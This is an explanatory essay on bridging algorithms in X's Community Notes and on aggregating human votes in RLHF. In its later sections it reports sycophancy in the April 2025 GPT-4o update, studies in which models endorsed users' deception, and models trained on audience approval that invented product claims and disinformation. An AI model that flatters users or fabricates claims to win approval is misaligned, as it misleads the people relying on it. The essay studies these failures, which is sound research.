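According to Selvam and colleagues, X displays a note if its intercept exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. Both notes pass here, but only because the example sets μ to zero. If μ were 0.25, P's intercept would fall to 0.25 and Q's to 0.45, so only Q would pass. X also applies other checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists one that requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would exclude P with either value of μ.

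### Why the model needs regularisation

A new note often has ratings from only one camp. Suppose five members of the larger camp have called a note helpful and nobody else has rated it. An intercept of 1 and a factor of 0, which describe a note that everyone finds helpful, would fit these ratings perfectly. An intercept of 0 and a factor of 1, which describe a purely partisan note, would fit them equally well, so the ratings aren't enough to tell which description is right.

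Regularisation settles it by adding a penalty for large values. With the settings that Andreou and Sirivianos took from X's published code, the computer minimises:

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The model penalizes a large intercept five times as heavily as an equally large factor, so it attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. With the raters still fixed at +1, the five-vote note gets an intercept of 0.17 and a factor of 0.83. A million more approvals from the same camp would leave the intercept at 0.17. But if three of the five raters came from one camp and two from the other, the intercept would be 0.97.

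The penalties can also cause rejections to raise a note's score. Note P's intercept is 0.5, but it would be 0.17 if only the larger camp had rated it. Without the smaller camp's ratings, the model predicts that this camp would rate P at −0.67. Its actual ratings of 0 are higher than that, so the model raises the intercept to fit them. Selvam and colleagues prove that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score in the full model too, which is one reason to have checks besides the threshold.

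### Did bridging change how people rate?

Bertani and colleagues studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, comparing the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch, with the score falling from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means a perfect split. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

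There is little evidence that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8, compared with 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The model's own helpfulness scores didn't change significantly.

X told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so they may have changed their behaviour in response. The programme was also growing and the news was changing. Bertani and colleagues found the same pattern among people who contributed in both periods, which makes it less likely that newcomers caused it. However, the study had no comparison group that kept the old rule.

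### Do displayed notes reduce the spread of misleading posts?

Community notes seem to reduce reposts if they appear early. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. People across the political spectrum also tend to trust community notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers, according to work cited in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026).

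Most notes arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its displayed note, whereas half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If the rate of reposting kept halving every six hours, 95% of reposts would happen before a note with the average delay appeared. A note that halved later reposts would prevent only 2.5% of the total, compared with about 35% if it appeared after three hours.

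Bridging causes part of the delay, because the system has to wait for raters from both sides. A platform could lower the threshold for fast-spreading posts, but it would then show more notes that one side considers wrong or unfair.

### Accurate notes that never appear

By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues found that X was displaying 7.9% of them and had classified 4.0% as not helpful. The other 88.1% had the status "needs more ratings". About 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but most notes hadn't received enough agreement from both sides.

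Many of the notes that are never shown may not deserve to appear. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on the same side of the main political divide as their writers, and some notes just argue with a post. But accurate notes also go unshown. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never reached the public.

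The subject of a note makes a large difference to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted some of the notes by keyword and calculated how many in each group X had published.

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
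| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Almost nobody defends a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, so a warning about one easily wins support from both sides. But a correct note about an election result may fail because one side rejects the result. These figures can't show how often that happens, since notes on divisive topics might also fail because they are less accurate. Even so, bridging is most likely to withhold a correction where people disagree most about the facts.

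Some posts never get a note. X lets ordinary users request one, and *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. Volunteers had written notes on 53.6% of them. Political posts were less likely than others to get one, and the requests seem to have prompted notes on only about 12% of requested posts.

Bertani and colleagues describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement. The trade makes sense if a wrong or partisan note does more damage than a missing one, for instance by making people distrust all notes. It makes less sense for a false claim about where to vote, which may do its harm in a single day.

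### A few very active raters

Note rating is very unequal, like voting elsewhere. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings and found that the most active 20% of raters supplied roughly 80% of them. These raters also took sides more consistently than the rest, tending to endorse corrections of posts from accounts linked to one party and reject corrections of posts from accounts linked to the other.

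To see how much the heaviest raters matter, the researchers reran X's published code without their ratings. When they removed the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost their "helpful" status. Removing 10,000 raters changed many more results. The paper describes these 10,000 as about 0.007% of raters, but they are about 0.8% of the 1.3 million people in the data.

Ten people can affect thousands of notes, but this doesn't show that they bias the system. Many notes sit close to the threshold, and losing any large batch of ratings would push some of them below it. To distinguish bias from this effect, the researchers would need to compare their result with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random. In the simplest version of bridging, one side also can't outvote the other by rating more notes. But if a few heavy raters supply most of one camp's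 ratings, they in effect decide what the system treats as that camp's opinion.

Small language communities, by contrast, have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the rule doesn't seem to treat Greek notes unfairly once people have rated them. X uses separate scoring models to help newer and non-English communities, but none of the 149 published Greek notes got its status from the model for language groups.

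### Organised voting

Bridging makes it hard for one side to push a note through, but easier for one side to block a note. In the opening example, if all 20 members of the smaller camp rejected note Q, its intercept would drop from 0.7 to 0.35, below the threshold, even though 56 of the 100 raters would still approve of it. This power to block is close to the veto that Calhoun wanted for each major interest.

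Some people have tried to use that veto. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but a note can also lose its status as ordinary ratings come in.

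Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated accounts could also make a note falsely appear to have broad support. X has since added protections against this, on top of existing measures such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before it displays a note.

### A second line of disagreement

X's model places everyone on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people to test whether one line is enough. They interpreted the main line as the political left versus the right. A second line seemed to separate people who trust institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, from people who don't.

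Adding almost any line improves the fit to past ratings, so the researchers tested predictions on held-back ratings from a later set of data. With no lines, the typical error was 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. One line reduced it to 0.309 and two to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289.

Suppose 100 raters divide evenly into four groups: left-wing people who trust health agencies, left-wing people who don't, right-wing people who trust them and right-wing people who don't. A note corrects a false claim about vaccines. All 50 raters who trust the agencies call it helpful, and none of the others do. Half of the left and half of the right approve, so a model whose only dimension is left-right politics gives the note an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0. It would give the same values to a dull note that a random half of the raters found helpful.

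The published notes are consistent with this. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line, compared with 11.7% of those that divided them most on it.

Adding the second line to the model wouldn't by itself get the vaccine note shown. Its intercept would still be 0.5, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that such notes scored low in both versions of their model. X would have to decide which divide a note must cross. If a note had to win support across both, even fewer notes would appear. If crossing either one were enough, the vaccine note could appear with support from trusting people on the left and right, but so could a false note with support from distrustful people on the left and right.

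The name "institutional trust" is also an interpretation. The researchers learned people's positions from other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. Two lines predicted these ratings much better than one, but the second line in that test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the second line in the main analysis. There is good evidence that a second kind of disagreement exists, but less evidence that it is about institutional trust.

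### Do raters conform?

In September 2022, the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's ratings agree with a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. Someone who expects an accurate note to fail might therefore rate it as not helpful, or not rate it, to protect their score.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this kind of conformity by estimating each rater's position before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the model's measure of shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Notes on controversial topics also became relatively less common.

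These are the changes you would expect if people were hiding their opinions to keep their privileges. They are also what you would expect if bridging had persuaded people to judge notes on their merits. The timing makes it harder to blame Rating Impact for all of it, since Bertani and colleagues found that the division between raters had begun to weaken in March 2022, six months before the score existed. (Bertani and colleagues suggest that the score may explain the rise in negative ratings, because faulting a note is easier than checking its sources. But on the dates given by Alimohammadi and colleagues, the score arrived only in the last month of the period they studied.)

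Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding raters for being consistent instead of for agreeing with the outcome. Their method predicts each rating from the note's quality and the rater's generosity and viewpoint, then measures how much the rater's actual ratings vary around those predictions. Erratic raters would lose some influence, but those who reliably side with the minority would keep theirs. This would remove the incentive to guess the outcome. The method also predicted new ratings better than X's model did, but that doesn't show that the displayed notes would be more accurate.

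### Testing bridging in whole feeds

Community Notes uses bridging to decide whether to attach a correction to a post. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested related ideas for ranking the posts themselves. Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election, much longer than Piccardi and colleagues' experiment or Meta's election experiments. Participants kept the normal feed or received one of five alternatives.

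| Change to the feed | Participants | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank constructive posts higher | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Rank constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should like ("Diverse Approval") | 1,433 | Not significant |
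| Add news from a range of reliable sources | 1,444 | −0.044 |

The normal feed went to 2,729 people. (The six groups add up to 9,709, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 9,386.)

Across all five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in polarization in the United States. Part of the change came from participants feeling cooler toward their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

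The study had ten main outcomes, so a result that passes the usual 5% test for one of them could be due to chance. The estimates for all five feeds pointed in the same direction, which is reassuring. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

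Diverse Approval comes closest to cross-party approval. For each political post, a language model judged whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find it valuable, interesting and engaging. The system replaced political posts with ones that met this standard. It had no significant effect on polarization. But the two feeds that did have significant effects reduced polarization by more than 0.04 standard deviations, so a test with a group this size could easily have missed an effect as small as the overall average.

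Diverse Approval also significantly reduced the time people spent on X, while the other four feeds seemed to increase it. Across all five feeds, daily use rose by about 19 seconds on X and fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. So a company wouldn't necessarily lose much by trying such changes, although on this evidence X would have less reason to choose Diverse Approval.

None of the five feeds used votes from opposing groups. A language model's guess about an average Republican may miss what real Republicans like, and it may favour posts that sound balanced. The result is therefore weak evidence against a feed that used real votes, as Community Notes does. Like Meta's experiments, this one couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect larger effects then, because users would have a reason to write more constructive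 posts. That is plausible, but users might also learn to imitate whatever the system rates as constructive.

### Bland agreement and justified dissent

Suppose a factory's internal message board ranks posts by averaging the approval rates of workers and managers. A post about the summer party gets 80% approval from both groups and scores 80. A post about a missing safety guard on a machine gets 90% from workers and 10% from managers and scores 50. The party post ranks first, although the missing guard matters more. Critics of bridging worry that it rewards posts nobody minds and lets people bury complaints about themselves.

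Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, which should leave room for productive conflict. It isn't meant to make everyone believe the same things. On this view, a post that explains the danger so well that managers take it seriously should rank higher on the board than one that calls them murderers.

This is a good reply when managers object to the tone of a complaint, but not when they object to the complaint itself, because their disapproval lowers the score however politely the workers write. The difficulty comes from using approval to measure understanding, since a manager might dislike the post and still learn from it why the workers are angry. Ovadya and Thorburn discuss other signals, including surveys, and a board could ask readers whether a post helped them understand the other group. Managers could still answer dishonestly,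 but honest ones could credit a post they disagreed with.

The result also depends on which divide the system tries to cross. If the software grouped people by political party instead of by job, workers from both parties would support the post about the guard, and it might score well. Community Notes infers its divide from the ratings, using the disagreement that explains the most of them. A group with a grievance that neither large camp shares may be too small to affect which divide is used.

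Blandness is less of a danger for notes than for feeds, since even a dull note has to correct something. The factory could reduce both problems by using bridging for the top post and dividing the remaining places among the groups in proportion to their size, which would keep the post about the missing guard on the page. This compromise wouldn't work for Community Notes, because a note either appears under a post or doesn't.

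## What happens when language models are trained on majority approval?

Developers often use votes to decide which answers a chatbot should give. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose one, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers like the winners. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become the dominant way to fit language models to people's preferences, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025).

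### From votes to a score

Raters can vote on only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot might give. Developers therefore use the votes to train a reward model, usually another language model, which gives any answer a score. The standard link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 raters choose A and there are no other answers, the best gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

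The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises:

average score − λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model gave A and B equally often and λ is 1, the trained model gives A 75% of the time, which matches the vote. With a weaker penalty, such as λ = 0.2, the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1. The model then gives A 99.6% of the time, so the quarter of raters who preferred B would almost never see it.

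Users can also vote on a single answer, instead of a pair, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A company can train a model on these votes by adding a reward for answers that users are likely to approve of.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

Reward models usually pool votes without accounting for who cast them. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty rank them x, y, z, and the other 40 rank them y, z, x. A majority of 60 prefers x to both y and z, but the reward model gives y the highest score.

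*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any score. Under the Borda count, each rater gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
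|---|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| y | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| z | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the same votes shows how the majority's preference gets lost.

| Comparison | Actual share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer x to y | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer x to z | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer y to z | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all of these votes, and the best compromise puts y above x because everyone prefers y to z. Without z, x would beat y by 60 to 40. Adding z, an answer that nobody ranks first, reverses the order of x and y, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

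A developer who wants to avoid annoying people might prefer y, since forty raters rank x last and nobody ranks y last. But y wins because of a formula the developer may have chosen for convenience.

Raters can also gain by lying. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer x claimed to prefer z to y, y would drop to 119 points and x would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable to manipulation.

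When there are only two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. The same was true of the school's vote on the mocking video. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

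Averaging numerical ratings would give the better answer here, if students rated honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that always gives one definite set of scores can correctly rank options by average benefit in every case from comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Real reward models can't give every answer any score, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that describe each answer by a fixed list of features and add up the features with learned weights. They test two requirements:

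- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model should too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences between pairs form a consistent order that the model can represent, the model should adopt that order.

The Borda count meets the first requirement but fails the second, as the example with x, y and z shows. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward model is restricted in this way, the Bradley-Terry method can fail both. For example, a model that scores answers only on length and warmth might weight length heavily because that fits most of the votes. It could favour a long answer over one slightly shorter and warmer, even if every rater preferred the warmer one.

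Large reward models learn their features as well as the weights, so the proof shows a possible fault but not how often it occurs. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that meets both requirements, though their analysis assumes that each rater ranks all the answers.

### How much can pooling cost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by "distortion", the highest average benefit that any permitted way of answering could give users, divided by the average benefit they actually get. A distortion of 2 means users get half of what was possible. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values multiplied by β. A higher β means users more consistently choose the answer they prefer.

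Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users value answer A at 1 while everyone else values it at 0. That 20% value every other answer at 0, and the rest of the users value each of those answers at 0.1. The people who value A choose it over a rival 99.3% of the time, and the others choose it 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. The rivals also win half of their comparisons with each other. A is worth 0.2 on average and each rival only 0.08, but the votes don't show that A is better.

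Cases like this limit what any method can guarantee when each user makes only one comparison. The table uses the formulas of Gölz and colleagues without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| β | How often a user chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
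| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as users become more consistent, because users who always choose the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is. Wavering between two answers would show that they are close in quality.

The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF much worse. A reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, but the penalty may leave the chatbot to choose among answers that raters seldom compared. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which distortion grows exponentially with β, and others in which it has no upper limit. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much users of real chatbots lose.

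### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

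Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test specifically for flattery and went with the users' reaction. Since thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, the trial's good results were weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

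The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the votes, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It promised to test for flattery before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model.

Someone who shows a chatbot a poor business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and so may the next person with a different poor plan. If everyone approves of praise for their own work, any voting rule that follows unanimous preferences will favor flattery. Flattery therefore results from people approving of answers they might not value on reflection, rather than from pooling different people's votes.

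### How common is flattery, and what does it do?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models said on average that 51% were not at fault. The test therefore measures flattery against a popular vote, which probably reflects American norms. But these voters were strangers to the dispute, whereas a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer comes from the person asking for advice.

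Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people read a chatbot's answer about an imaginary dispute. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The table compares the flattery groups' average ratings with those of the other groups.

| Rating | Imaginary dispute | Real conflict |
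|---|---|---|
| How far the person was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People who got flattering answers also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. According to The Decoder, making the answer sound more machine-like or labeling it as AI-written made no difference.

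The ratings measure what people said just after reading or chatting, and some may have apologised later anyway. The researchers couldn't tell who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter people either more or less.

Participants in the experiments rated flattering answers as better, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score flattery higher. This makes it plausible that training on votes made the 11 models flatter people, but the tests of those models don't show that it did.

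### Training a model to win a majority

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on a majority's choices. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. A separate language model played an audience of 20 people, who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred.

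The trained models won between 50.1% and 56.3% of contests against their original versions. Another language model checked the texts for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training.

| Content flagged | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about a product | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Disinformation in a campaign statement | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
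| Populist rhetoric in a campaign statement | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in a social media post | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. With a second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article had said at least 78.

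One explanation is that the audience chose between texts without checking them against the original description, so an invented selling point could win votes. But misleading claims and win rates didn't always rise together. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by more than half, while its sales pitches won only 50.1% of contests. Llama's posts became more accurate and still won more often. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could have come from the extra training rather than the majority's preferences.

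Real people also compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after the second kind of training, and they chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This supports using simulated customers, but only for sales, and it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading descriptions.

### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Votes also influence which models companies and users consider best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site fits a Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores.

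The leaderboard therefore has the same weakness as a reward model. If x, y and z were chatbots, y could come first even though most visitors preferred x in a direct comparison. The maker of y could also gain by entering z, a weak model that loses to y every time.

The order also depends on which pairs the site shows. In the example, x would take first place if visitors compared it with y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that for some patterns of comparison, the top model can be worse for the average user than another model by an arbitrarily large factor. They suggest that other voting rules might work better but leave the question open.

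*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, criticised the site for letting some companies privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best result. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing its Llama 4 models. LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the paper's conclusions and replied that it is not unfair to a company if a rival submits more models.

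Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting more votes would reduce the error. Testing many versions would still help a company learn what visitors like, which may include flattery.

### Other ways to combine the votes

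One alternative is a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability so that no other answer or mix of answers would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the example with x, y and z, it always chooses x. For Priya, Leo and Sam, whose preferences over a recipe, a match report and a poem formed a cycle, it gives each post a one-third chance.

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, describes a simple way to find such a lottery, proposed by Brandl and Brandt. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an answer. At each step:

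1. Someone draws two balls at random.
2. A randomly chosen person says which of the two answers they prefer.
3. The loser's ball gets the winner's label, and both balls go back into the urn.
4. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random new label, so that no answer disappears for good.

Under certain technical conditions, the average mix of labels over time approaches the maximal lottery. The process doesn't need a score for each answer, so it can handle cycles.

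Nash learning from human feedback applies a similar idea to language models. Gölz and colleagues prove that it always achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. But the usual objections to majority rule apply to it. In the example, the 40 people who rank x last would always get x.

A chatbot could instead give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for groups that overlap, such as teachers, parents and city residents. Ten groups can produce up to 1,023 combinations, so training a separate model for each combination would soon leave too few votes per model. The proposed method trains one model that takes users' group memberships into account, and each rater needs to make only one comparison.

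With enough votes, the method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many raters overall as one that makes up 10%. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the benefit. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the benefit its best fixed choice could provide, compared with 78% under Nash learning. In a second test, a language model instead of people rated six answers to one question. It's uncertain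 whether the gains would carry over to real conversations, where answers are far more varied. The developer must also choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

Heymann's own method also adapts the lottery to the information the system has about a user, such as past choices. So far he has tested it only on generated data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that requires no information about who voted. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer and marks the answer down when the range is wide, which suggests that raters disagree about it. They tested the method on votes from two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and the other about avoiding harm. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of votes preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The best version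 of their method did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2%, compared with 68.2%).

Like bridging, training a language model on majority approval favours answers that different raters can agree on. But it might also suppress advice about the Pell Grant, because most other students don't want it even though low-income students value it.

Giving each group its own answers would help with the Pell Grant but could make flattery worse. A chatbot that learns what each person approves of could learn which kind of praise works best on them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes strengthened the effects of flattery, but had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.
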